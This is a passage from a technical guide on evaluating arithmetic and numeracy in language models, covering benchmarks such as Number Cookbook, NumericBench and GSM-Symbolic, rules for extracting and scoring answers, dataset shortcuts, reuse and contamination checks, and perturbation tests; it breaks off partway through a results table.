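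With about 1,000 questions for each combination and length, a full run would take roughly 800,000 questions even if every task stopped at 20 digits, so most evaluators will run a sample. Yang and colleagues group the results into four bands of length, which is worth copying because a single average can hide large differences between short and long numbers. In 2024, GPT-4o added integers of up to 4 digits almost perfectly but got only about 15% of sums right at 15 to 20 digits.

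NumericBench, the 2025 suite from *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, has about 23,500 questions on six abilities:

| Ability | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Pairs of numbers with three decimal places | 12,000 |
| Recognising numbers | Strings such as "effV2x98o7Lo", which contains three numbers | 2,000 |
| Finding a value | Number lists, stock tables, weather records | 3,000 |
| Comparing values | The same | 3,000 |
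| Summarising values | The same | 3,000 |
| Continuing a pattern | Number sequences | 500 |

Each stock or weather question comes with about 27,000 tokens of data. A typical question is on which date the air pressure was highest among the days with little cloud. For everything except arithmetic and the strings, the model picks one of eight lettered options, so guessing gets 12.5%. Three students scored 100% on every ability they tried except continuing a sequence, where they got 52.6%, so a model that scores 50% on that task does about as well as they did.

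### Prompts and worked examples

A prompt should state the form of the answer as well as the question. Yang and colleagues, for example, told models to return an integer without commas or a fraction in its lowest terms. They then tested two models on easy questions to check that they could follow the prompts. This check takes little effort, and a model that gets 2 + 3 wrong is probably failing to follow the instructions.

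Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower a score. When Yang and colleagues added five to each prompt, Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, improved from 68% to 100% at picking the larger of two short decimals, but its score on short integer additions fell from 93% to 83%. Testers should therefore use the same number of examples for every model, and ideally report results with and without them.

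Small models may score poorly on multiple-choice questions because they can't follow the letter format. In *Arkios* (2026), an English–Nepali model answered reading questions by choosing A, B, C or D. It scored 24.0% in Nepali and 23.6% on the same questions in English, both about what guessing would get. The model couldn't follow the letter format in either language, though the Nepali score alone had looked like a sign of poor Nepali. An evaluator who runs NumericBench can check for this problem by asking some questions without options and marking the number the model gives.

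### Finding the answer in the reply

Published tests use different rules for extracting the answer from a reply. Yang and colleagues take the first number of the right form after the equals sign that ends their prompt. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, asks the model to box its answer, using a formatting command common in mathematical writing, and takes the last boxed integer. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, remove all commas and take whichever string of digits is closest to the right answer.

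The table shows how these rules, and the common rule of taking the last number, would mark five replies to "What is 744 + 543?" The first-number and last-number rules are in their simplest form, which treats a comma as the end of a number.

| Reply | First number | Last number | Last boxed number | Closest to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1287 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1287, in a box | Right | Right | Right | Right |
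| 1,287 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 744 + 543 = 1287 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Maybe 1287, but really it is 1387 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Only the last reply is wrong, and two of the four rules accept it. Bie and colleagues chose a lenient rule on purpose. It does little harm with long sums, because a model is unlikely to write the right 40-digit number by accident, but it would work badly for a question whose answer is 3, since almost any written working contains a 3.

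For models that show their working, a reasonable default is to remove commas and take the last number as the answer. The evaluator should save the full replies, so that another rule can be tried without rerunning the test, and should count replies with no answer separately. NumericBench left out several models built for mathematics because they produced so many unusable replies. One of them repeated −8509 until it reached its output limit.

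### Exact and digit-by-digit scoring

Number Cookbook rightly uses exact match as its main score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Yang and colleagues add two scores that help explain the errors. Digit match is the share of the right answer's digits that the model got right, with missing digits counted as wrong. To compare digits, the scorer lines up whole numbers from the right and decimal places from the left. Length difference is how many digits too long or too short the model's answer is.

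Neither of these measures how far the answer is from the right value. Suppose the right answer is 4000:

| Model's answer | Size of the error | Digit match | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3999 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 9000 | 5,000 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 400 | 3,600 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 40000 | 36,000 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

Digit match is useful for diagnosing errors in long calculations. Bie and colleagues asked models for 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits and found two common mistakes. One was misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted a few places, which usually makes most of the digits wrong. The other was a carrying error in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, where the model carries when it shouldn't or fails to carry when it should, which often leaves the other digits correct. The two mistakes explained 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those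 by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5, all models from 2025.

The carrying slips seemed to occur independently, so a model that slips with probability p at each risky column gets a sum with n such columns right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

When two random numbers are added, about 19% of columns sum to 9 or 10, including carries. A model whose only errors are on 2% of these columns would get about 92% of 20-digit sums right but only 68% of 100-digit sums, even though its error rate per column is the same.

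The lengths of the numbers tested also affect the score. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. A test at 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overstated its accuracy.

### Direct answers and extended reasoning

Ni's August 2026 study ran both suites on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3. The study used Gemini at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, so it is a good test of what reasoning adds.

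Ni divides numeracy into two parts. Representational grounding means mapping a numeral to its value, so that the model gets the order and size of numbers right and treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal. Procedural grounding means calculating correctly, including on numbers longer than those in the training data. Ni sorts the Number Cookbook tasks into these two groups. Comparison, conversion, rounding, counting digits and giving a number's length are representational, while arithmetic, digit-by-digit operations and finding a digit are procedural.

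Every model did better on the first group, by about 19 points on shorter numbers and 27 on longer ones. Ni takes this as evidence that the two abilities are distinct, but part of the gap comes from guessing. In the original list, 8 of the 17 combinations in the first group ask for the larger or smaller of two numbers, so a model that guessed would get about half of these right, while a guess at a long sum is almost never right. How the tasks are grouped is also debatable, since rounding is a procedure and finding the fourth digit of a number is hardly a calculation.

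| Number Cookbook score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, lowest reasoning | Gemini 3, highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, shorter numbers | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| Exact match, longer numbers | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
| Digit match, shorter numbers | 89.5 | 88.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Digit match, longer numbers | 65.2 | 62.0 | Not reported | Not reported |

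The digit scores suggest that GPT-5.4 and Claude fail in different ways. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often, but on longer numbers its wrong answers must have had about 42% of their digits right, on average, compared with about 24% for Claude. These figures follow from the digit scores because an exact answer has all its digits right. Random digits would match 10% of the time.

Extended reasoning raised Gemini's score on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%. The gain was about 29 points on procedures and 9 on mapping numerals to values. One would expect this if written steps help a model keep track of carries but don't change how it reads the numerals. Average token use per question rose from 293 to 6,247, about 21 times as many.

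However, the lowest setting probably did not test only direct answers. Gemini's visible replies to the same questions averaged 169 tokens at that setting and 38 at the highest, so the extra tokens were probably reasoning written in the reply. If so, the comparison is between a little reasoning and a lot, and direct answers without any reasoning might score lower than 63.4%. An evaluator who wants direct answers has to ask for them, set a short output limit and check the length of the replies.

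Extended reasoning lowered Gemini's score on shorter numbers by 6.1 points. Ni calls this overthinking, but the drop could also have occurred because some replies reached an output limit before giving an answer. Counting the empty replies would show which explanation is right.

### When the ranking changes

GPT-5.4 came last on Number Cookbook's shorter numbers but first on every NumericBench set in Ni's results. Gemini at the lowest setting came first on Number Cookbook but was far behind on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with changed numbers.

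| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, lowest reasoning | Gemini 3, highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic "in context" | 84.8 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| NumericBench, lists of 100 numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, main version | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, with one clause added | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |

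Ni concludes that handling numbers in isolation and using them in a text are partly separate skills, and that GPT-5.4 is better at the second. That may be true, but the arithmetic rows are weak evidence for it. The ranking changed between NumericBench's ordinary version, which asks for "a + b", and its version in context, which asks for "a plus b", but both are close to bare arithmetic and test much the same skill.

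The scoring may explain some of this. Extended reasoning helped Gemini a great deal with long numbers in Number Cookbook, but its NumericBench arithmetic score barely changed, staying at about 77%. If the remaining errors were mistakes in calculation, more reasoning should have fixed some of them. NumericBench expects answers to two decimal places although its numbers have three, so a model that gives 5.755 instead of 5.76 may lose the mark. Marking the same replies again with a small tolerance would show whether rounding accounts for some of the errors.

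Claude's score of 33.9% on lists of 100 numbers is also surprising, because the same model could count more than 600 identical items in Dai and Fan's experiments. Finding a value in a list is a different task, but the gap is large enough to justify reading some of the wrong answers.

### Scores that need a rerun

Two of the GSM-Symbolic results look more like faults in the test run than poor numeracy. Gemini solved 26.4% of the problems at its lowest setting, but Ni notes that leading models now get more than 95% on GSM8K, the set these problems come from. Claude scored 9.8 points higher on the version with an extra clause, which should be harder.

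The way the scorer extracts answers could explain Gemini's score. GSM8K includes a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A model that writes "48 / 2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72" has solved it, but a scorer that takes the first number after an equals sign records 24. This would lower Gemini's score most at the lowest setting, where it seems to put its working in the visible reply, and least at the highest, where the working is hidden, which matches the pattern in the table.

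A tight output limit would have a similar effect, since a reply cut off halfway has no final answer. It would affect longer problems more, which is consistent with Gemini's fall to 10.5% with the added clause. Neither fault explains why Claude improved. If each version had only 100 problems, the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points, so Claude's gain could be chance. With 500 problems in each, the margin would be about 5 points and chance would be unlikely.

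Ni reports running all the models through a single intermediary service at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their replies. The paper doesn't give the prompts, the extraction rule, the output limit or the number of questions. Ni also counts 44 combinations in Number Cookbook instead of 41, perhaps because some tasks have an easy and a hard version.

Before rerunning the test, the evaluator should mark the original replies again, if they still exist, once by the first number, once by the last number and once by a person's judgement. Comparing the results would show how many marks were lost to errors in extracting the answers. The evaluator should then count how many replies stopped at the output limit. If neither check finds a problem, the evaluator should send a sample of problems directly to each company's own service, because an intermediary can apply its own limits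 or ignore a reasoning setting. Until someone makes these checks, Gemini's 26.4% shouldn't count as evidence of how well it solves word problems.

### Tools

Yang and colleagues told models not to use tools, to measure what the models can do alone. When a model has a tool, an addition test mostly measures whether the model uses it. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. It was far more accurate on long sums with code, but it still made errors when it didn't call the tool or copied the result wrongly.

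Ni recommends tools for finance, engineering and medicine, but points out that the model still has to pick the right numbers and write the right equation. Evaluators testing a product with a calculator should therefore leave it on and use questions with numbers in a text, where these mistakes can occur. To test the model itself, they should turn off every tool and check the logs, since some services run code by default.

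### The newest models and the number of questions

All the models in Ni's study now have successors. The closest results for newer models are from Mohsenvand's test of 31 October 2026, which used 220 sums and products and allowed no tools. Every model below ran at a high reasoning setting, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply.

| Model | Sums of up to 100 digits (60) | 300 digits (20) | 1,000 digits (20) | Products of up to 20 digits (120) | Total (220) |
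|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |

The three strongest models made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits, so a test of integer addition at Number Cookbook's lengths could no longer separate them. Mohsenvand didn't test fractions, scientific notation or questions about digits, which might still separate them.

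Mohsenvand counted the replies that ran out of tokens. They accounted for eight of Gemini's 11 errors on 1,000-digit sums and 17 of DeepSeek's 18, so a higher token limit might have raised both scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were in finished replies that looked just like its correct ones. Reasoning can also hurt a weak model. The very small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the problems without reasoning but only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on the other 217.

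Twenty questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that fails on 14% of 1,000-digit sums has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 questions, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. A one-problem difference, like the one between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude, is too small to show which model is better.

Giving two models the same questions makes a comparison more precise, because only the questions where they differ matter. If one model gains a questions and loses b out of n, the standard error of the difference is

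√(a + b) / n

and the 95% margin is about twice that. Mohsenvand used this formula to check whether training a small model to call an arithmetic tool had damaged its reasoning. On 250 word problems it lost only 1.6 points, but the standard error was 3.4, so the test could have missed a serious loss. On 1,069 fresh problems the trained model gained 139 and lost 201, a fall of 5.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is clearly a real loss.

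Scores with the same name are not always comparable. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses Number Cookbook's three scores, but only on some of its tasks and with numbers of up to 7 digits. Its average can't be compared directly with Ni's average, which covers all the tasks and longer numbers. For others to use a result, the evaluator should publish the list of tasks, the number lengths, the number of questions at each length, the exact prompt, the reasoning setting, the output limit, the rule for extracting answers and the model's replies.

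## Checking the datasets for shortcuts, reuse and leaks

Even a carefully run test is misleading if a model can find the right answers without using the numbers. An evaluator can check a dataset for this in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. The early steps need only the dataset and a small program, while the last needs people to write new items.

### Baselines that see part of each item

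A model shouldn't be able to answer an item from only half of it. For entailment, the usual check is to compare a hypothesis-only baseline with the majority baseline. For word problems, one baseline is given only the question and another only the context (the story without the question).

Ravichander and colleagues ran the entailment version on EQUATE (accuracy in %):

| Set | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
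|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 57.8 | 49.4 |
| NewsNLI | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| RedditNLI | 58.4 | 40.8 |
| Stress Test | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| AwpNLI | 50.0 | 50.1 |

The hypothesis-only model never beat the majority baseline by more than 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. But it was trained on MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and not on EQUATE, so it could find only the clues that both collections share. Evaluators should train a hypothesis-only model on part of the dataset they are checking and test it on the rest.

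Mishra and colleagues did that for NumGLUE. The table leaves out Task 1, where every version scored close to zero, and Task 3, the comparison questions.

| NumGLUE task (F1) | Majority baseline | Question only | Context only | Whole item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Physics and chemistry | 13.9 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 37.5 |
| 4. Fill in the blank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 31.4 |
| 5. Reading, numeric answer | 7.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 68.2 |
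| 6. Reading, other answer | 3.8 | 25.1 | 3.0 | 70.2 |
| 7. Quantity entailment | 36.5 | 32.8 | 0 | 85.7 |
| 8. Arithmetic word problems | 1.2 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

Mishra and colleagues concluded that both partial baselines do poorly, and their average scores are low (13.3 and 8.8). But some of the individual scores are higher. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, a model that never saw the sentence with the blank scored more than half as high as one that did. Most of these stories allow only one sensible calculation, so the model can guess it. If Joan found 70 shells and has 27 left, the answer is very probably 43. Writing two questions with different answers for each story would remove this shortcut.

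The context-only score of 0 on entailment is a result of the test format, so it doesn't show whether the task has shortcuts. The model had to copy its answer from the text it received, but the words "entailment, contradiction or neutral" were attached to the hypothesis, which the context-only test left out. A score far below chance usually indicates a formatting problem like this one.

### Clues left by construction

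When a program writes the items, its rules can leave a pattern that gives away the label. The Stress Test is the clearest case. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, took about 2,500 sentences from algebra problems and made three pairs from each:

- **True:** change one number and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it, whichever fits. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement".
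- **False:** either change a number and add nothing, or keep the number and add one of the phrases ("Tim has more than 350 pounds").
- **Undecided:** swap the two sentences of the true pair.

The phrase's position therefore almost determines the label. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) reports how often each label occurs with each position. Its description swaps the premise and hypothesis compared with that of Naik and colleagues, which the table follows.

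| Where "more than" or "less than" appears | True | False | Undecided | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 0 | 1,235 | 0 | False |
| In the premise | 66 | 66 | 2,532 | Undecided |
| Only in the hypothesis | 2,466 | 1,231 | 0 | True |

Three rules that ignore the numbers get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%. In the last row, the false pairs keep the original number and the true pairs change it, so a fourth rule could check whether the numerals match. Adding it should raise the score to about 98%.

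None of these rules requires knowing which of two numbers is larger. The program never generated a pair such as "Tim has 350 pounds" and "Tim has more than 750 pounds", where the comparison is false. Adding such pairs would have forced a model to compare the numbers.

In the same counts, nearly every true hypothesis contains one of the phrases and nearly every undecided one lacks them, so a model that saw only the hypothesis could label about 66% of the Stress Test correctly. Stress Test pairs make up 78% of NumGLUE's entailment task, so a good hypothesis-only model should score at least 51 there, but Mishra and colleagues' version scored 32.8. A low baseline score can mean either that the dataset has no clues or that the baseline failed to learn them. A simple safeguard is to count how often the most common words and phrases occur with each label.

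Another way to find such clues is a method Liu and colleagues call inoculation. They took two models that had been trained on ordinary sentence pairs and did badly on the Stress Test, and trained them further on a small number of Stress Test pairs. One model, ESIM, needed 100 pairs to do as well on the Stress Test as on ordinary pairs, and the other needed 750. A model is unlikely to learn to reason about quantities from 100 examples, so ESIM had probably learned the rules in the table. Both models also got much worse at ordinary pairs, which suggests that the rules don't hold elsewhere.

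Before this extra training, the clues made the test look harder than it is. All six models that Naik and colleagues tested scored between 21% and 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, and the models tended to answer "true" when words overlapped. That mistake caused 78% of the errors shared by the best and worst models. A Stress Test score can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what the model trained on.

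Mahendra and colleagues cite the swapped pairs as one reason for leaving the Stress Test out of their benchmark. They also made their own "undecided" pairs by swapping, but then added pairs with the same pattern and a different label. For example, a pair in which both sentences contain a phrase can be true or undecided. A premise with an exact number is still a clue, because it never leaves this kind of hypothesis undecided, but that follows from the meaning of the sentences rather than from how the researchers built the set.

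### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

An evaluator can estimate the share of wrong labels by asking people to label a sample without seeing the official answers. Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 Stress Test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the program's label on 91. With a sample of 100, the agreement rate for the full dataset could be from about 85% to 97%.

Some of the Stress Test's labels are doubtful, so a careful reader should lose some marks on it. BERT and RoBERTa scored 99% to 100% after training on it, so they have probably learned how the program assigned the labels.

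Mahendra and colleagues' other reason for dropping the set was that some sentences contain several numbers, which may also explain some of the doubtful labels. In the full sentence about Tim, he has 350 pounds of cement "in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". If the program changes only the 50 to "less than 80", it is unclear what the new sentence says about the bags. Mahendra and colleagues also checked AwpNLI by hand and removed pairs with wrong labels or incomplete hypotheses. Anyone using the original version should do the same.

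Near-duplicates matter when a model is trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Chen and colleagues looked for them in the Stress Test, using NumGLUE's random split. They found 316 pairs that appeared in both the training and the evaluation data, and removed them from training. When they then deleted every numeral, 2,229 pairs matched, and about 80% of the matches had the same label. A model could get those right by memorizing the sentence and ignoring the numbers.

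Each sentence produced three pairs, and the random split gave each pair a 70% chance of landing in the training data. For any test pair, the chance that neither of the other two pairs from its sentence is in the training data is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. About 91% of the test pairs therefore share a sentence with a training pair.

To prevent this, an evaluator can replace every numeral with a placeholder, group the items that become identical or nearly so, and put each group entirely on one side of the split. Mishra and colleagues did something similar for reading passages, but apparently not for entailment. Their filter for very similar questions also seems to have removed nothing from the entailment task, since its 9,702 pairs exactly match the combined size of EQUATE's other four sets and all 7,596 original Stress Test pairs.

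### Pooling unequal sets

EQUATE's five sets contain 9,606 pairs, of which 7,500 (78%) belong to the Stress Test. If a model gets every Stress Test pair right and 60% of the others, its accuracy over all the pairs is

(7,500 + 0.6 × 2,106) / 9,606 = 91.2%

The model is only a little better than guessing on four of the five quantity entailment sets, though its overall score makes the task look nearly solved. If each set counted equally, its score would be 68%.

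This is close to what happened with BERT after Chen and colleagues trained it on each set:

| Set | Pairs | BERT (micro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 64.4 |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 72.3 |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 60.4 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 59.2 |
| Stress Test | 7,500 | 99.9 |
| All pairs pooled | 9,606 | 92.4 |
| Each set counted equally | | 71.2 |
| Each set counted equally, without the Stress Test | | 64.1 |

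(The pooled figure assumes that BERT would do as well on the whole Stress Test as on the part kept for testing.)

NumGLUE reports a single score for all of its entailment pairs, so readers can't see this difference. Its best overall model scored 85.8. A model could get that score with 100% on the Stress Test pairs and 35% on the others, or with 82% on the Stress Test pairs and 100% on the others. The human score of 96.5 has the same problem, since about 78 of the 100 sampled pairs would have come from the Stress Test.

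The three rules about phrases would get 64% of the entailment pairs right even if they failed on everything outside the Stress Test. Entailment is one of eight equally weighted tasks, so this would add 8 points to the overall score. The best model in 2022 scored 48.8 overall.

An evaluator who uses EQUATE or NumGLUE's Task 7 should report a separate score for each of the five sets. If a single figure is needed, the average of the four sets other than the Stress Test is the most informative, although it is fairly noisy because RTE-Quant is so small.

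### Reuse: the same word problems in several suites

Numeracy suites take much of their material from one another and from a few older collections of school word problems, so a model's success on three suites is weaker evidence than it would be if the suites were independent.

| Test | Where its items come from |
|---|---|
| AwpNLI, part of EQUATE | Arithmetic word problems, some from the same source as a collection called MultiArith |
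| NumGLUE Task 4 (blanks) | A repository of word problems by Roy and Roth, who also made MultiArith |
| NumGLUE Task 7 (entailment) | All five sets in EQUATE, including AwpNLI |
| NumGLUE Task 8 (word problems) | MAWPS, a repository of word problems, and two older collections |
| Quantitative 101, entailment part | All five sets in EQUATE, including AwpNLI |
| Mahendra and colleagues, arithmetic | AwpNLI, MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and UMWP |
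| Mahendra and colleagues, comparison and notation | The same word problems, plus sentences from Wikipedia |

Mahendra and colleagues took their "undecided" arithmetic pairs from UMWP, which consists of problems from MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP with a piece of information missing. The same story can therefore appear in their benchmark once with an answer and once without.

The overlap appears in the published examples, where both Mishra and colleagues and Mahendra and colleagues illustrate entailment with a problem about Sam, who had 9 dimes and got 7 more from his dad.

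How much this matters depends on the suites. The entailment scores from EQUATE, NumGLUE and Quantitative 101 come from essentially the same pairs, so if they agree, they should count as one result. AwpNLI makes up at most 12% of the arithmetic pairs in Mahendra and colleagues' benchmark (722 of 5,869), so the results on that benchmark are more independent. But the other pairs are similar short school problems, and a model that has learned their usual wording will do well on all of them. Mahendra and colleagues removed duplicates within their own benchmark, but that doesn't help someone who compares its scores with NumGLUE's.

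Reuse can also affect training. Veerendranath and colleagues trained models on 4,225 problems from MAWPS, SVAMP and ASDiv and tested them on AwpNLI. For Flan-T5, they turned the MAWPS problems into sentence pairs, with false answers within 5 of the right one, which closely resembles the method used to build AwpNLI. Flan-T5's score nearly doubled, BERT's rose from 59.2 to 69.0, and RoBERTa's hardly changed (57.6 to 58.2).

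These models also had a calculator on AwpNLI, so the gains may be real. RoBERTa's result shows that seeing similar problems doesn't guarantee a higher score. To test whether the gains are real, researchers could remove every training problem whose wording matches an AwpNLI premise once the numbers are masked, retrain the models and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Contamination

Veerendranath and colleagues listed their training data, but the companies behind the strongest models rarely do. Anyone can also download EQUATE, NumGLUE and the benchmark by Mahendra and colleagues, so an evaluator should assume that a current model may have been trained on them.

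Where the training data are public, as for the OLMo models, the evaluator can search them for test items. The search should cover the original word problems as well as the sentence pairs made from them. If a model has memorized that Sam ends up with 16 dimes, it can label "Sam has 16 dimes now" as true without adding 9 and 7, even if that sentence pair was not in its training data.

An evaluator without access to the training data can give the model the first half of an item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but a failed completion proves little, because a model can memorize an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

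A more direct method is to write a new test that resembles the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Its new set, GSM1k, has problems that people wrote from scratch to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

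That result doesn't carry over to newer models, which have had more time to absorb GSM8K and the many texts that quote it. It is also harder to repeat now. Leading models get more than 95% on GSM8K, so even a model that had memorised many answers would gain only a few points from them. The 95% margin of error for the difference between an old and a new test is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

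where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items. If a model scores 97% on 1,000 old problems and 95% on 1,000 new ones, the margin is 1.7 points, so the 2-point gap is barely detectable. With 250 problems in each set, the margin is 3.4 points and the gap could easily be chance.

A gap can also appear because the new problems are harder. To check for this, the evaluator can give both tests to people, or to a model that finished training before the old test came out. If that model shows the same gap, a leak can't be the cause. Tests like AwpNLI are built from older word problems, some from 2015 or earlier, so the model must have finished training before those came out too.

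Recent physics test sets make much of this checking unnecessary. For example, models can't have memorised the test items in MedPhysBench, because a secret key determines them, though the models may have trained on similar problems. The same approach would suit most numeracy tests, since a program can easily produce new quantities and labels, but the evaluator would need to check the program's output for the kinds of clue found in the Stress Test.

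### What the six checks can't settle

A dataset can pass all six checks and a model can still score well on it without using the numbers. NewsNLI passes the baseline check, since its hypotheses alone reveal almost nothing about the labels. Yet the 2018 version of GPT did much worse when Ravichander and colleagues changed the quantities in some of its true pairs, apparently because it had relied on the similar wording of the two sentences. A baseline that is given only one sentence can't detect that. Counting words by label finds only the clues that someone thinks to count, and none of the checks makes up for skills that a dataset leaves out, such as estimation. The checks can show that a score isn't the result of a known flaw in the data, but researchers have to change the numbers to find out whether the model's answers depend on them.

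## Changing the numbers or the wording and seeing what breaks

Perturbation tests make small, controlled changes to a problem and compare the model's answers before and after. If a change keeps the operations the problem calls for, accuracy should stay the same. If Joan has 70 shells and gives away 43, a model that really subtracts should do just as well when the numbers are 68 and 21, or when Ana replaces Joan. If Joan instead finds 43 more shells, the model should add, and its answer should change.

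Each kind of change tests a different claim:

| Change | Joan's problem | Right answer | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Ana had 70 and gave away 43 | 27 | The model doesn't depend on a familiar text |
| New numbers of the same length | 68 and 21 | 47 | It calculates and doesn't recall the answer |
| Larger numbers | 70,412 and 43,958 | 26,454 | Its skill extends beyond common numbers |
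| An irrelevant number | Five of the 70 shells were pink | 27 | It picks out the numbers that matter |
| Another operation | Joan found 43 more | 113 | It reads the text to choose the calculation |
| A missing number | Joan gave some away | Can't tell | It notices when it can't calculate |

A model that always subtracted the second number from the first would pass the first four rows and fail the last two, so a test needs both kinds of change. EQUATE's changed-number test exposed GPT's reliance on wording only because the new number changed the correct label. Asking one problem in several formats, as Mishra and colleagues did with the problem about John's apples, tests something narrower because the numbers and the story stay the same.

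### One story, ten sets of numbers

Mahendra and colleagues varied the story and the numbers separately. They made templates by blanking out the numbers in 500 of their arithmetic pairs, 100 for each of the four operations and 100 undecided. They also generated 500 equations, 100 correct ones for each operation and 100 that were false under all four, such as 12 and 3 giving 5. They paired each template with ten equations and each equation with ten templates, which produced 5,000 items.

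An addition template makes a true pair with an addition formula and a false pair with any other formula. Undecided templates stay undecided whatever numbers go in. For example, a pet store that has 43 Siamese cats and 32 house cats and sells 22 has 53 left. But if a cafeteria orders 43 red apples and 32 green ones, and 22 students want fruit, we don't know how many apples each student took, so whether 53 are left is undecided.

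The researchers scored each template T in two ways:

accuracy(T) = (1/N) × Σ [f(xₖ) = yₖ]

invariance(T) = (1/N) × the largest value, over the labels c, of Σ [f(xₖ) = c]

Here N is 10, f(xₖ) is the model's label for item k, and yₖ is the correct label. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, so invariance is the share of items that received the model's most common label.

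Suppose the template is "Joan had ___ shells and found ___ more", with the hypothesis "Joan has ___ shells now", and an imaginary model answers like this:

| Numbers | Right label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 17 | True | True |
| 40, 31, 71 | True | True |
| 8, 6, 14 | True | True |
| 63, 20, 83 | True | True |
| 150, 275, 425 | True | False |
| 12, 5, 7 | False | False |
| 30, 8, 22 | False | False |
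| 9, 4, 36 | False | True |
| 56, 7, 8 | False | False |
| 12, 3, 5 | False | True |

Seven of the ten labels are correct, so accuracy is 0.7. The model answered "true" six times, so invariance is 0.6. A perfect model would have an invariance of 0.5 on this template, and one that always answered "true" would have an invariance of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5. High invariance is good only when all ten items have the same correct label, as they do for an undecided template.

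Mahendra and colleagues found that templates with an invariance near 1 were mostly those whose correct label is "undecided", and that an invariance of 1 usually came with an accuracy of 0. The models hardly ever answered "undecided", so they could easily give the same wrong label to all ten items of such a template. By contrast, a model that answers "false" to every item of the shell template still gets half of them right.

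The scores for each formula across its ten stories were more encouraging, because most models changed their answer when the same numbers appeared in different stories. Mahendra and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were using the context, but a model that guessed would also change its answers. A tester should therefore also calculate the invariance of the correct labels and compare it with the invariance of the model's answers. Accuracy varied more between templates than between formulas, so the wording seems to have mattered more than the particular numbers.

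### School problems with new values

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. Each template has variables for the names and numbers, a range for each variable, and conditions such as that a division must come out whole. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 problems. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models solved.

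GSM-Symbolic includes harder sets made by adding clauses to problems. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. If bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

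Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of them:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
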